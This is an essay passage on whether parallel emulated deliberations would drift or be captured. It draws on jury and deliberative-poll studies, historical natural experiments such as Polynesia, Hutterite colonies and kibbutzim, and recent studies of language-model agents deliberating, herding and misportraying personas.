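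*Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes another experiment, in which people passed stories about an imaginary island along hundreds of separate four-person chains. The original stories contained facts but no rules. One said that purple berries were poisonous to creatures called Glerks, so it was unsafe for Glerks to eat them. New social norms emerged as people passed the stories along.

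Nobody in these chains needed to argue for a rule or gain from it. This looks like drift in the strict sense, because it came from copying rather than from reasons. If the same kind of story tends to acquire the same kind of rule whoever tells it, separate chains would drift in the same direction. Comparing their conclusions wouldn't reveal this drift, but comparing each chain's last version with its first would.

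### Juries that heard the same case

Most of the experiments described so far involved very little discussion. Visitors to the music website saw numbers, and Macy's participants saw party colours. Jurors have to talk to each other and agree on an answer, and researchers can give the same case to many juries.

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries of about six people each, with over 3,000 jurors in total. The juries considered punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than just compensate its victim. Jurors recorded their own judgements before discussing the case, so the researchers could compare those judgements with the verdict.

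If a jury averaged six independent figures, verdicts on the same case would vary about 41% (1/√6) as much as individual jurors' figures. Schkade and colleagues reported that discussion instead made the erratic dollar awards even more erratic, with large awards becoming much larger and small ones even smaller.

The juries also shared a bias, in that their dollar awards were systematically higher than the figure the median juror had favoured beforehand. Schkade and colleagues think that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. This may be because "they deserve to feel it" is simpler to say than "half a million is enough". Each jury deliberated separately, but the same feature of the argument pushed them all upwards. Discussion therefore increased the spread between verdicts and shifted their centre, and measuring the spread would reveal only the first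 problem.

An earlier study, *Shared outrage and erratic awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), found that people acting as jurors largely agreed about how outrageous a defendant's behaviour was and how severe the punishment should be. Their dollar awards varied widely, however, because the dollar scale has no upper limit and nothing fixes what a given amount means. Christiano's emulated person, who has to output a number, might have the same difficulty. When comparing runs, it would help to ask each one to rank a set of possible futures too, since runs could agree about the ranking and still produce very different numbers.

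Even on a rating scale, discussion shifted the mock juries' judgments of how severe a punishment should be, raising high ratings and lowering low ones. Psychologists call this group polarisation. A group whose members start out leaning one way hears more arguments for that side and ends up leaning further.

Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie saw something similar in Colorado in 2005. They formed ten small groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, while members of each group came to agree more with each other. To someone watching only one group, this would have looked like a healthy consensus forming.

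The mix of people within each run therefore matters when choosing seeds for parallel deliberations, as do the differences between runs. Seeding one run with monks and another with traders helps to test the influence of a starting culture, but discussion among like-minded people may widen the initial differences between the runs. Including both monks and traders in every run should weaken that effect, but makes the influence of the starting culture harder to identify.

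### Thousands of small groups in 32 countries

Deliberation doesn't always increase polarisation. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers in which about as many found that deliberation increased polarisation as found that it reduced it. The paper's own evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which a representative sample reads a balanced briefing, talks in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after.

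The largest of these, in 2022, covered 32 countries and 19 languages. In more than 2,000 online groups, 6,342 people discussed safety and governance in virtual worlds. In a second, in 2023, 1,529 people in 792 groups discussed generative AI. The software assigned people to groups at random and gave each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time. Thousands of other people answered both surveys without taking part in anything else.

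In 2022, the spread of opinion typically fell by only 4% among people who deliberated and 7% among those who only answered the surveys. Deliberation had very different effects on different questions, however, so an average over all of them would make it seem to have done very little. Disagreement increased on 28 of the 71 questions and decreased on 43 among people who deliberated, while it increased on only 2 among those who didn't.

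The spread can also stay the same while people change places. Suppose half of a group supports a policy and half opposes it, and discussion persuades everyone to switch sides. The average and the spread do not change. Goyal and colleagues detect such changes by checking, for every pair of participants, whether the one who was more favourable before is still more favourable afterwards. They use Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It is 1 if nobody changes places and about 0 if the final order is unrelated to the first.

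For the typical question in 2022, τ was 0.248 among people who deliberated and 0.296 among those who didn't. About 38% of pairs therefore swapped places with deliberation and 35% without it. The difference was small but appeared on 69 of the 71 questions, and the 2023 poll had a similar result. Most of the swapping would evidently have happened without deliberation, since people often give a slightly different answer when you ask them again. People comparing emulated deliberations would need a similar baseline for how much disagreement is just noise. They could get one by asking the members of each run the same question twice within a week.

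Goyal and colleagues regard swapping as a sign that people are reconsidering and not just drifting towards the middle. Propaganda could also cause swapping if it works better on some people than on others. Swapping shows that individuals changed their opinions, but explaining why requires other evidence.

For a third poll, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities, the researchers had transcripts from 116 groups. They used a language model to label 6,232 statements by whether they supported the proposal under discussion. Groups that heard more support moved further towards the proposal. Average support that was half a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a shift of 0.8 points on the survey's 0 to 10 scale. People who said nothing about a proposal moved in the same direction as their group, though by less.

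So groups with the same agenda moved in different directions depending on what people happened to say in them. The comments may not have caused all of this movement, because someone who had already changed their mind after reading the briefing would also speak in favour of their new view.

Statements moved opinion more when speakers justified them, while new ideas made no detectable difference. This may not show that sound reasoning persuades people, because the language model counted a statement as justified if it included examples or anecdotes. A moving story about one person would score well even if it was unrepresentative, and so might a skilled demagogue's speech.

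### From a few hours to thousands of years

The typical visitor to the music website listened to one song and downloaded none. Even participants in the deliberative polls attended at most four sessions. These experiments are good evidence about what happens early in a deliberation, when a few people can set its direction, but they provide little evidence about the slow changes that worried Armstrong. Jacobs and Campbell sped up turnover by replacing members, but this method can't speed up the growth of a new theory or institution.

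Low stakes probably make people more willing to follow a crowd. Nobody loses much by downloading a mediocre song, and nobody has to pay what a mock jury awards. *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (Diamond, Murphy and colleagues, 2011) studied real jury deliberations in 31 cases and found that jurors were critical of the sums that lawyers suggested. People who knew that their conclusion would guide a powerful AI might be more careful still, but they would also have much more reason to manipulate each other.

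Few of the tasks in these experiments had a right answer. The coloured cards, Asch's lines and van de Rijt's visual puzzle did, but punitive damages have no known correct amount. For most of the questions, researchers could measure whether groups agreed and whether influence had changed their answers, but not whether the change was an improvement.

Emulated deliberations could start every run with exact copies of the same people, which is impossible with human volunteers. Salganik and colleagues had to allow for chance differences between the people in each world, because anyone who visited a second world would already have been influenced by the first. If two runs with the same emulated people reached different conclusions, the people outside could rule out differences between the original members and look for the first event that differed.

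## Isolated communities as natural experiments

Some communities have lived apart for centuries, whereas laboratory groups last for hours. When several of these communities began with the same people or the same ideas, their histories are a little like parallel deliberations that have already run. Researchers call such a comparison a natural experiment because events, rather than an experimenter, separated the groups.

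### Seeds, isolation and runs in history

Jared Diamond and James Robinson edited the best-known collection of these comparisons, *Natural Experiments of History* (2010). Harvard Magazine's *Applying "natural experiments" to the study of history* (2010) describes the book's eight examples as a case for using quantitative methods alongside the qualitative ones that historians use more often. The method is to find societies that started out alike, identify what later differed between them, and ask whether that difference explains how they turned out.

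| Communities | Seed | What kept them apart | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynesian islands | Settlers from one culture | Open ocean | Roughly 500 to 800 years |
| Hutterite branches | Three congregations of one church | Separate leaders | Since the 1870s |
| Israeli kibbutzim | Young socialist immigrants | Separate property and votes | Since 1910 |
| American communes | Founders with many different creeds | Distance and rules about outsiders | Months to more than a century |
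| Tasmania and mainland Australia | Peoples once joined by land | A strait 200 km wide | About 10,000 years |

Nobody assigned the founders of these communities at random or gave them identical surroundings. Most members were busy growing food and raising children, and spent little time working out what to value. But their values and skills changed over much longer periods than any experiment could cover.

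### What random copying does by itself

It helps to know how much communities would differ by chance before looking for a cause of their differences. In the simplest model, N people each start with a different view. In every round, each person picks a random member of the group and adopts the view that member held in the previous round.

1. Two people pick the same member with probability 1/N. They then hold copies of one view.
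2. Otherwise they have copied two different members, and the same question arises about those two members one round earlier.
3. The chance that the two lines of copying never meet in t rounds is (1 − 1/N)^t. So the chance that two people hold copies of the same original view is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^t.

After 100 rounds, this is about 0.87 in a group of 50 and 0.02 in a group of 5,000. Small closed groups therefore become nearly uniform by chance, and separate groups become uniform on different views. The larger group takes 10,000 rounds to reach 0.86. *Model 9*, part of an online tutorial on cultural change, similarly notes that small populations are more likely to lose traits by chance.

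If people start with only two views and change them only by copying one another at random, the chance that a view eventually takes over equals the share of people who held it at the start. Suppose that in each of two separate groups, 60% of the founders care more about fairness than happiness. Both groups will settle on fairness 36% of the time and both on happiness 16% of the time, so they will end up on opposite sides 48% of the time. If the share is 90%, ten separate groups will all settle on fairness about 35% of the time, even though nobody has given a reason for it. Across a very large number of groups, about 90% would settle on fairness, so comparing them would only measure the share of founders who favored it at the start.

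New ideas make a group's views less uniform. If each of N people invents a new view with a small probability u in each round and otherwise copies, the chance that two people's views match settles at about 1/(1 + 2Nu). With u = 0.01, that chance is about 50% in a group of 50 and 1% in a group of 5,000.

Real people don't copy each other at random, but the random-copying model is a useful baseline. If separate communities differ less than it predicts, something is probably keeping them similar. If a view that everyone held at the start disappears, random copying can't be the whole explanation, because it never introduces a new view.

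### Three Polynesian societies

The settlement of Polynesia came close to a planned experiment. In a review of a 1984 book by the archaeologist Patrick Kirch, Cox and Janetski asked readers to imagine an ideal experiment in which people from a fairly uniform culture settle islands that differ in size, latitude, temperature, wildlife, fresh water and reefs. Polynesian settlement was much like this. Voyagers reached Mangaia, the Marquesas and Hawai'i and settled there some time between about 1000 and 1250, and by the time James Cook reached Hawai'i in 1778, the three societies had become very different. Kirch compares them in a chapter of Diamond and Robinson's book, which Currie (2010), in *Tests in Time*, praises as an excellent example of how far this approach can go.

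Mangaia has about 50 square kilometres, and its people fought repeatedly over the small part they could irrigate. After each war, the winners redivided that land among themselves. The Marquesas have about 1,000 square kilometres, much of it in steep valleys, and suffered severe droughts. Chiefs there competed with priests and warriors, and nobody ruled all the islands. Hawai'i has more than 16,000 square kilometres. Its chiefs became something like kings, claimed descent from the gods, and took tribute from commoners who had lost their own claims to the land.

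Random copying explains little of this. If a round is one generation, the islands had about 30 rounds, and the chance in the formula would reach only 0.6% in a society of 5,000 people. With yearly copying for 750 years, it would still be only 14%. Differences between the islands themselves explain more, since Hawai'i could feed enough people to support a large nobility and Mangaia could not. The islands also weren't completely isolated, because long voyages between island groups seem to have continued for some generations.

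Kirch wanted to know how surroundings affect a society, so the variety of islands suited him. Anyone looking for drift would prefer several identical islands. Emulated deliberations could have identical surroundings. If the people outside the emulation instead gave some runs much more space or computing power than others, they might unintentionally determine each run's politics.

### Galton's problem

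The three societies also had much in common, including chiefs, sacred prohibitions and human sacrifice. They may have inherited these practices from the same ancestors, so we can't conclude that each society separately found them useful.

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent, since some might have inherited or borrowed their customs from a common source. This question, now known as Galton's problem, is the same one that the effective number of runs addresses. Suppose that 20 societies have both kings and human sacrifice and another 20 have neither. If the first 20 descend from one society that had both, and the other 20 from one that had neither, there may be only two independent pieces of evidence that kings and human sacrifice go together, rather than 40.

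Watts, Sheehan and colleagues tried to correct for this in *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016). They studied 93 societies that speak Austronesian languages, a family that stretches from Madagascar to Easter Island and includes the languages of Polynesia. Sacrifice occurred in 5 of the 20 egalitarian societies (25%), 17 of the 46 with moderate inherited differences in status (37%), and 18 of the 27 with rigid ones (67%). To find out whether these figures reflected more than shared ancestry, they used a phylogenetic method, which borrows the family trees of evolutionary biology:

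1. They took family trees of the societies that linguists had built by comparing basic vocabulary. Since nobody knows the exact tree, they used a large sample of plausible ones.
2. They marked which present or recently recorded societies had sacrifice and which had inherited rank.
3. They fitted one model in which the two traits change independently along the branches, and another in which the chance of gaining or losing one depends on whether a society has the other.
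4. They checked which model made the recorded pattern more probable.

The method in effect counts changes along the tree rather than societies at its tips. The model in which the traits depended on each other fit the data better. Watts and colleagues concluded that sacrifice helped keep inherited rank in place once it had arisen and made a move to rigid classes more likely.

The correction assumes that institutions are inherited along the same tree as vocabulary. If a chief borrowed a ritual from an unrelated neighbour, the tree will show the wrong origin for it. The usual models also assume that rates of change are the same on every branch. The biologists Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed in 2015 that, even with a perfect tree, tests of this kind can indicate a strong association when both traits arose only once, on the same branch, and many descendants kept them.

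One advantage of emulated deliberations here is that the people outside would know which runs branched from which, because they created the branches. If ten runs branched from two earlier ones, they could avoid counting a conclusion those two had already reached as ten separate findings.

### Hutterite colonies and their old sermons

The Hutterites, a Christian church whose members hold property in common, began leaving Russia for the United States in 1874. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Hutterites Timeline*, three colonies in South Dakota grew into three separate branches, each named after its founding leader: a blacksmith, a man called Darius and a teacher. FEEFHS, a federation of family history societies, gives the scholar John Hostetler's count of 229 colonies and about 20,000 people in the early 1970s, and a 1996 estimate of at least 400 colonies with about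 90 members each.

Separate colonies all still hold property in common and share most of their beliefs. If members had only copied each other at random, the colonies should by now have settled on many different doctrines. In a closed group of 90 people who copied each other this way once a year, two members would have an 81% chance of holding copies of the same view after 150 years.

One reason is that colonies aren't isolated from each other. Families marry between colonies of the same branch, and a colony that grows too large divides in two. The preachers also read from the same sermons, most of them centuries old. A shared text is a strong defence against drift, but only because it makes other changes difficult too, including ones the founders ought to have welcomed.

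The agreement among colonies also partly reflects who stayed. FEEFHS notes that an unknown number of Hutterites left communal life and do not appear in the colonies' records. Someone who surveyed only the colonies would miss these people and find that everyone believes in common property.

### Why so many kibbutzim gave up equal pay

Kibbutzim are Israeli communities that held property in common and, for most of the twentieth century, shared income equally among members. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) dates the first to 1910 and most of the others to the 1930s and 1940s. Their founders were mainly young socialists from eastern Europe. In 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim, with about 120,000 members.

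From the 1970s the kibbutzim borrowed heavily. In 1985 a government programme against inflation made their loans much more expensive, which left some kibbutzim close to collapse and others unharmed. From the late 1990s, many began to pay members roughly what their work would earn on the market. Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report* describes a model of this kind as the most common today.

Many kibbutzim debated equal pay democratically, for two years on average, and then rejected it by overwhelming majorities. An outsider who saw only these conclusions would find them impressive, and would not see that wealth had a lot to do with which kibbutzim reached them. Abramitzky found that richer kibbutzim kept more equality, and that wealth explained more of the variation than ideology. Members who left lost their share of the common property, so a rich kibbutz gave its most productive people a reason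 to stay. More than 20% of members left between 1983 and 1995, and the most productive were the most likely to go. Departures like these can change the majority view in a community even if no member's view changes.

Individual opinions also changed. *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2025) compared the kibbutzim that the crisis hit hardest with the rest. Before the crisis, more than 90% of their votes went to left-wing parties, and earlier voting did not predict which kibbutzim would suffer. Afterwards, the ratio of other votes to left-wing votes rose 18 percentage points more in the hard-hit kibbutzim than in the rest, and the effect lasted more than twenty years. Surveys showed a similar shift towards markets and away from socialism. When the banks and the government later forgave much of the debt, members trusted their leaders again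 but did not return to their old economic views. The new pay systems moved opinion further in the same direction, but explained only 11% to 16% of the crisis's effect.

Whether this was drift depends on why people changed their minds. Abramitzky and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that members took the crisis as proof that an equal system could not last. The founders might have accepted that as a reason. But people in the kibbutzim that escaped the crisis could see what was happening to their neighbours, so they had much the same evidence about socialism. If the evidence alone had changed people's minds, their views should have shifted about as much. The effect was also stronger among those who had been adolescents or young adults at the time, which suggests that living through the crisis mattered more than any argument about it.

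Part of the original outlook survived the pay reforms. Support for equality fell sharply afterwards, but support for a safety net for weaker members grew. Someone who compared the kibbutzim only on pay would have recorded a reversal of values, when members may have kept the purpose of equal pay and changed their minds about the method.

Researchers could trace all this to the debts only because the crisis had hit some kibbutzim harder than others. If it had hit them all equally, the two years of debate would have seemed a sufficient explanation.

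### Communes that lasted

Nineteenth-century American communes are about the closest historical parallel to Armstrong's researchers in a house without internet. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected the rules and rituals that 83 of these communes imposed on their members, such as restrictions on food, dress, sex and contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but demanding rules made no such difference among secular communes.

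Comparisons between communes can mislead because only the communes that last are available to compare. Suppose 100 communes begin, half with strict rules and half with lax ones, and that a strict commune has a 95% chance of surviving each year and a lax one 85%. After 30 years about eleven will be left, nearly all of them strict. None of them will have changed its rules, but a visitor might conclude that independent communities discover the value of discipline.

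The factors that help a commune survive also seem to vary by period. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other factors. Population, age and owning the land did matter, but none of these has much to do with whether a commune's beliefs are true.

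Emulated deliberations could fail in similar ways if their members quarrel, go mad or refuse to answer. The people outside would need to record those runs as well as the ones that produce a conclusion. If most of the runs that took some argument seriously failed, agreement among the rest would be very weak evidence about the argument.

### Tasmania and the loss of difficult skills

People had lived in Tasmania for more than 20,000 years when rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that this isolation led the Tasmanians to lose some of their most useful skills. The Rocky Cape site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago it had one for every fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago it had none. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island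 a few centuries earlier. Europeans later recorded about 24 kinds of tool in Tasmania, while people across the strait on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more.

Henrich's explanation is a model of copying, though not a random one. Everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in the group. Learners typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread β, so a few do better than their teacher. In a group of N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

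Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The equation includes ln N because a larger group has more chances of producing an exceptional learner. Skill improves if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if it is smaller. If α is seven times β, the group needs about 600 learners, and if it is nine times β, about 4,500. When a population shrinks, the hardest skills to learn therefore decline first, while easy ones can keep improving.

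Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They write that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they were easy to make because it only took breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and performed elaborate songs and ceremonies, all of which are harder to learn. Henrich himself mentions a suggestion that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Vaesen and colleagues add that the model's result disappears if children learn only from their parents or follow the majority. By their count, six of eight studies that tested population size against other explanations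 for complex tools found that it had no effect.

Henrich and eight co-authors pointed out in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the original model already allowed for learning from parents, which only slows the change as long as people sometimes copy the most skilled. They also argued that the relevant population size is the number of people who share information, which a census of one group doesn't measure, and that several laboratory experiments support the theory. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment that doesn't support it, in which people made paper planes. Over the generations, the planes flew further if each newcomer could learn from one predecessor, but not if they could learn from two or four, perhaps because people couldn't keep so many designs in mind.

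In their reply, Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. Tasmania is currently weak evidence that isolation destroys skills, and a model whose conclusion depends on how people learn can't settle whether it does.

The possibility is still worth taking seriously, because careful argument is also a skill that most students learn imperfectly. A run with fifty members might slowly lose the ability to spot a subtle fallacy. Emulated people could prevent this by making exact copies of their best logician, which would reduce α to zero. But the copies would also share the logician's opinions, so the community would have fewer independent minds than members.

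### Whether deliberation needs competition

Dai and Christiano disagreed about a closely related question. Christiano hoped that AI would let people separate deliberation from competition. AI systems would make money and fight wars for people, who could take their time working out what they wanted. He admitted that competition also checks bad thinking, and that he found losing that check scary.

Dai asked whether human deliberation had progressed only because of competition. He thought present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or keep up with richer neighbours. Without such pressure, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, because people hold beliefs partly to show others how clever or loyal they are. New technology could also unintentionally disrupt good habits of reasoning.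 He thought failures of deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He thought competition might halve the loss from avoidable mistakes but would do little to reduce the rest. He saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Communist China might have changed course only because it had failed to solve basic material problems, but he didn't see much evidence for that, and he noted that violence and insecure property play an essential part in many cases of decline. Dai answered that direct evidence of permanent decline would be hard to find, since nobody can see the far future, but that he could already see severe decline in public debate on both the left and the right.

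None of the communities in this section tests the conjecture cleanly, because all of them faced some competition. The kibbutzim fit it best, since debt and high wages elsewhere forced members to re-examine a system they had supported with cheap loans. Polynesia fits it badly. Chiefs there fought each other for centuries, and the fighting favored those who could raise the most warriors, with no obvious benefit to anyone's reasoning. The communes competed with ordinary American life for members, and the winners were often those that made it hardest to leave. Tasmania had several societies that could compete with each other throughout its isolation, so if Henrich is right, they lacked people to learn from rather than competition. No one has measured standards of reasoning, which were Dai's concern, in any of these places.

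If he is right, isolating the runs from one another would deprive all of them of the discipline that competition provides. Their conclusions might differ while their standards all declined. People outside would notice the disagreement but miss the decline unless they also occasionally gave the members problems with known answers.

As a partial remedy, Christiano suggested that careful deliberators look out for choices that would make them lose to rivals "in the wild", and then ask whether they endorse those choices anyway. He also described an extreme version of Dai's view, in which everyone eventually goes wrong and the only cure is to keep splitting groups and selecting among them. Parallel runs would supply the groups, but someone would still have to decide which ones deserved to continue. Survival, the obvious test in history, favours strict communes and well-armed chiefs.

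### How much of the change was drift

There is little evidence that any of these communities changed its values through random copying alone. Most were too large or too young for it to have much effect, and the small Hutterite colonies shared the same sermons and steadily exchanged members. Fifty emulated people deliberating for 10,000 years would have much less protection against drift from random copying.

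Circumstance is a more convincing cause, and the kibbutzim are the best evidence for it because researchers could measure how hard the crisis hit each one. Unlike random copying, the crisis moved separate communities in the same direction, so someone who looked for drift only where communities disagreed would have missed the shift.

To be sure that a change was drift, we would have to ask the founders whether they accepted the reasons for it, and most of the founders are dead. Emulation would help a great deal, because the people outside could keep an untouched copy of each run's starting members, wake the copies at the end, and ask what they think of the result. The copies might still be wrong to reject it, as people often are about new ideas, or a skilled persuader might win them over.

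### Elders and kings

Capture leaves clearer traces, because somebody usually gains from it. In 1992 the Schmiedeleut, a branch of the Hutterites, split over their elder, Jakob Kleinsasser. According to *The Schmiedeleut Split*, an account on a Hutterite website, the allegations against him ranged from misuse of church funds to disagreement about the direction of the church. He also favoured higher education and took a strong stand against alcoholism, which alienated many members. His opponents wrote a new constitution and set up a committee to replace the elder's traditional role. Amish America's *The 3 Hutterite Groups* puts their side at about 120 colonies, twice as many as his, and describes it as more conservative in its customs. It adds that a banker from outside the church had supported the separation.

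The split is consistent with an elder having captured the church until a committee freed it, but also with a conservative majority having thrown out a reformer with a banker's help. It does suggest that division into colonies limits what one leader can do, since Kleinsasser kept only a third of them. If they had all been a single community, whoever won the argument would have controlled all of it.

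Polynesia is less encouraging. Hawaiian chiefs ended up with most of the land and a religion that justified this, and if Watts and colleagues are right, rulers in many separate Austronesian societies used human sacrifice to strengthen their position in a similar way. No single captor could have reached all those islands, but the societies had inherited beliefs about chiefs and gods that ambitious people in each place could exploit. Emulated runs with the same founders might also share a weakness, such as a habit of deferring to the cleverest speaker, which different captors could use to take over separate runs.

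Even calling this capture relies on modern opinions about kings and sacrifice. A Hawaiian chief comparing the islands in 1778 might well have decided that Mangaia was the one that had gone wrong.

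## Repeated deliberations among language models

Repeated discussions among language models are the closest thing that exists today to separately seeded emulated deliberations. Researchers can't rerun the settlement of Hawai'i to see whether it would produce kings again, but they can restart a discussion among models as often as they can pay for it, from exactly the same starting point or with one word of the instructions changed. They can also keep messages from passing between discussions and record every word.

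### Playing a person

Each participant in these experiments is an agent, a copy of a language model with its own instructions and sometimes notes on its earlier conversations. The instructions often describe a persona, such as an elderly farmer who values tradition.

An emulation would reproduce one particular brain, including traits that nobody had noticed or written down. A model playing a farmer has only a description of the farmer. It fills in the rest from its training, as it does for every other persona, so fifty personas on one model are not fully independent of each other.

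Language models often portray their assigned personas inaccurately. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (September 2026) built about 1,200 personas from real answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and personal freedom. The personas talked in pairs about topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Each had about six conversations and carried a summary of the earlier ones into the next.

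Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged which values each persona had expressed. On the strict measure, a persona counted as faithful only if it clearly leaned towards its assigned side. On the lenient measure, a persona that took a balanced position also counted.

| Model | Faithful in first two conversations (strict) | Faithful (lenient) | Drifted later (strict) | Drifted later (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
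| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Drift here means a difference between a persona's position in its first two conversations and its position over its whole history. The whole history includes those two conversations, so the measure may miss some late changes. Even so, far more personas failed at the start than drifted afterwards.

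In a smaller test with 82 personas, Atif and colleagues removed age, country, job and other personal details and gave the models only the values. Strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 39% for Gemma. The personal details had made the models' portrayals less faithful. This differs from brain emulation, which should improve with more data about the brain.

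### A shift in the same direction

Although drift rates were low, the population as a whole changed considerably. Initially, 10.3% of the personas were assigned both traditional and survival values. By the end, the judge put 18.4% of them in that group with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. The share with balanced positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0% with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini and 6.6% with Gemma. These figures compare assigned values with final ones, so they include both the few personas that drifted and those that never expressed their assigned values.

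The traditional-survival groups in the Gemini and Gemma societies both grew by about 27 percentage points or more, and they ended two points apart. Someone who treated the societies as two runs and compared only their final states would see good agreement and miss the growth. In general, if two runs start in the same place and each moves by a common amount c plus a chance amount of its own, e₁ or e₂, they end up e₁ − e₂ apart. The common amount cancels out, so comparing the runs can't detect it, however large it is.

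Comparing each chain's last version with its first would have revealed a shared drift in the stories about the imaginary island. Here the same comparison would have missed most of the problem, because the personas had already gone wrong in their first two conversations. Emulations could fail in the same way if the scanning or the software slightly distorted everybody's values. Waking an untouched copy of the starting members to judge the result wouldn't help, since the copy would have the same distortion, so someone would have to ask the original people.

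It isn't clear why the three models shifted in the same direction. Similar training text may have given them similar tendencies. But one judge scored all the conversations, and many of the topics concerned wages, prices or benefits, which could prompt talk about economic security whatever the speaker's values. The main shift also appeared without the personal details, so those details can't fully explain it.

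### Parallel worlds with one model in each

In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues published *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, which describes a version of the eight-world music experiment with agents instead of teenagers. They used 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and several small Gemma 3 models. Every agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had its own 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing what others had recommended. In the other 16, each with 720 agents, they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and eight of these worlds listed the most recommended songs first.

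With every model, when agents chose alone, two random halves of the same population produced nearly identical charts. When agents saw the totals, worlds with the same model and the same songs produced different hits. Worlds of models that reason step by step before answering were on average slightly more unpredictable than the human worlds, and worlds of the other models were more than twice as unpredictable. The first 30 agents' recommendations usually predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. The human charts had partly corrected themselves as more people took part, but the agents' charts did so less.

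The comparison with people is loose because the human participants heard the songs, while the agents only read lyrics. The comparison between worlds is much cleaner, and it reveals accidental hits just as it revealed accidental party positions among Macy's participants. The near-identical charts from agents choosing alone are harder to interpret, because they show what that model tends to recommend but not whether its recommendations are good.

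### Discussions that lose facts and disagreements

Those agents exchanged only numbers. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) studied agents that argued in words about 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 issues in the news. Each agent began with a yes-or-no position and some of the relevant facts. The groups used GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 and talked for three rounds.

Wan and colleagues measured the variety of positions by their entropy,

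H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of agents who hold each position. H is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the group splits evenly. It fell as the discussions went on, and it was much lower than in real discussions among people. Some of that gap may come from the setting, since people who argue in public often have no need to agree with anyone.

The agents also stopped mentioning facts that could have changed the answer. After three rounds, no agent in the group still mentioned between 22% and 72% of these critical facts, depending on the model, the type of issue and who could talk to whom. In one test on news issues, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical facts when they talked to each other but only 19% when they answered three times without talking, so discussion caused most of the loss. On easier moral cases, which a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts,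 groups still reached the wrong verdict 19% of the time.

In 59% to 76% of cases, the group's majority answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. Two random yes-or-no answers would match half the time, so the influence of the model's default answer was real but not overwhelming. If separate runs lose the facts that made them different and fall back on the same default answer, their agreement reflects that default.

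### Leaving the range of the starting opinions

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, published a mathematical account of this pull in the same month. It starts from a standard model of discussion in which people move part of the way towards each other's opinions. If agent i's opinion is x and its neighbour's is y, then in the next round

new x = x + ε(y − x),

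where ε is between 0 and 1. Suppose three agents put the probability that a patient has COVID at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. With ε = 0.5, the agent at 0.3 moves to 0.45 after hearing the one at 0.6. Every new opinion lies between two old ones, so nobody can ever go below 0.3 or above 0.6. A common variant also pulls people back towards their own first opinion, but that lies inside the range too, so the limit still holds.

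Pokharel and Dantu gave groups of three agents ten diagnosis problems, three times each. Every agent saw the same symptoms, and in each of five rounds it read one neighbour's previous answer. In 77% of the runs with Llama 3.1 70B, some agent's confidence in the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting confidence. With Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, this happened in 23% and 27% of runs. In one Llama run on a COVID case, confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

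To explain this, they added a pull towards a hidden anchor b, an opinion that the agent seems to hold but did not state at the start:

new x = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x).

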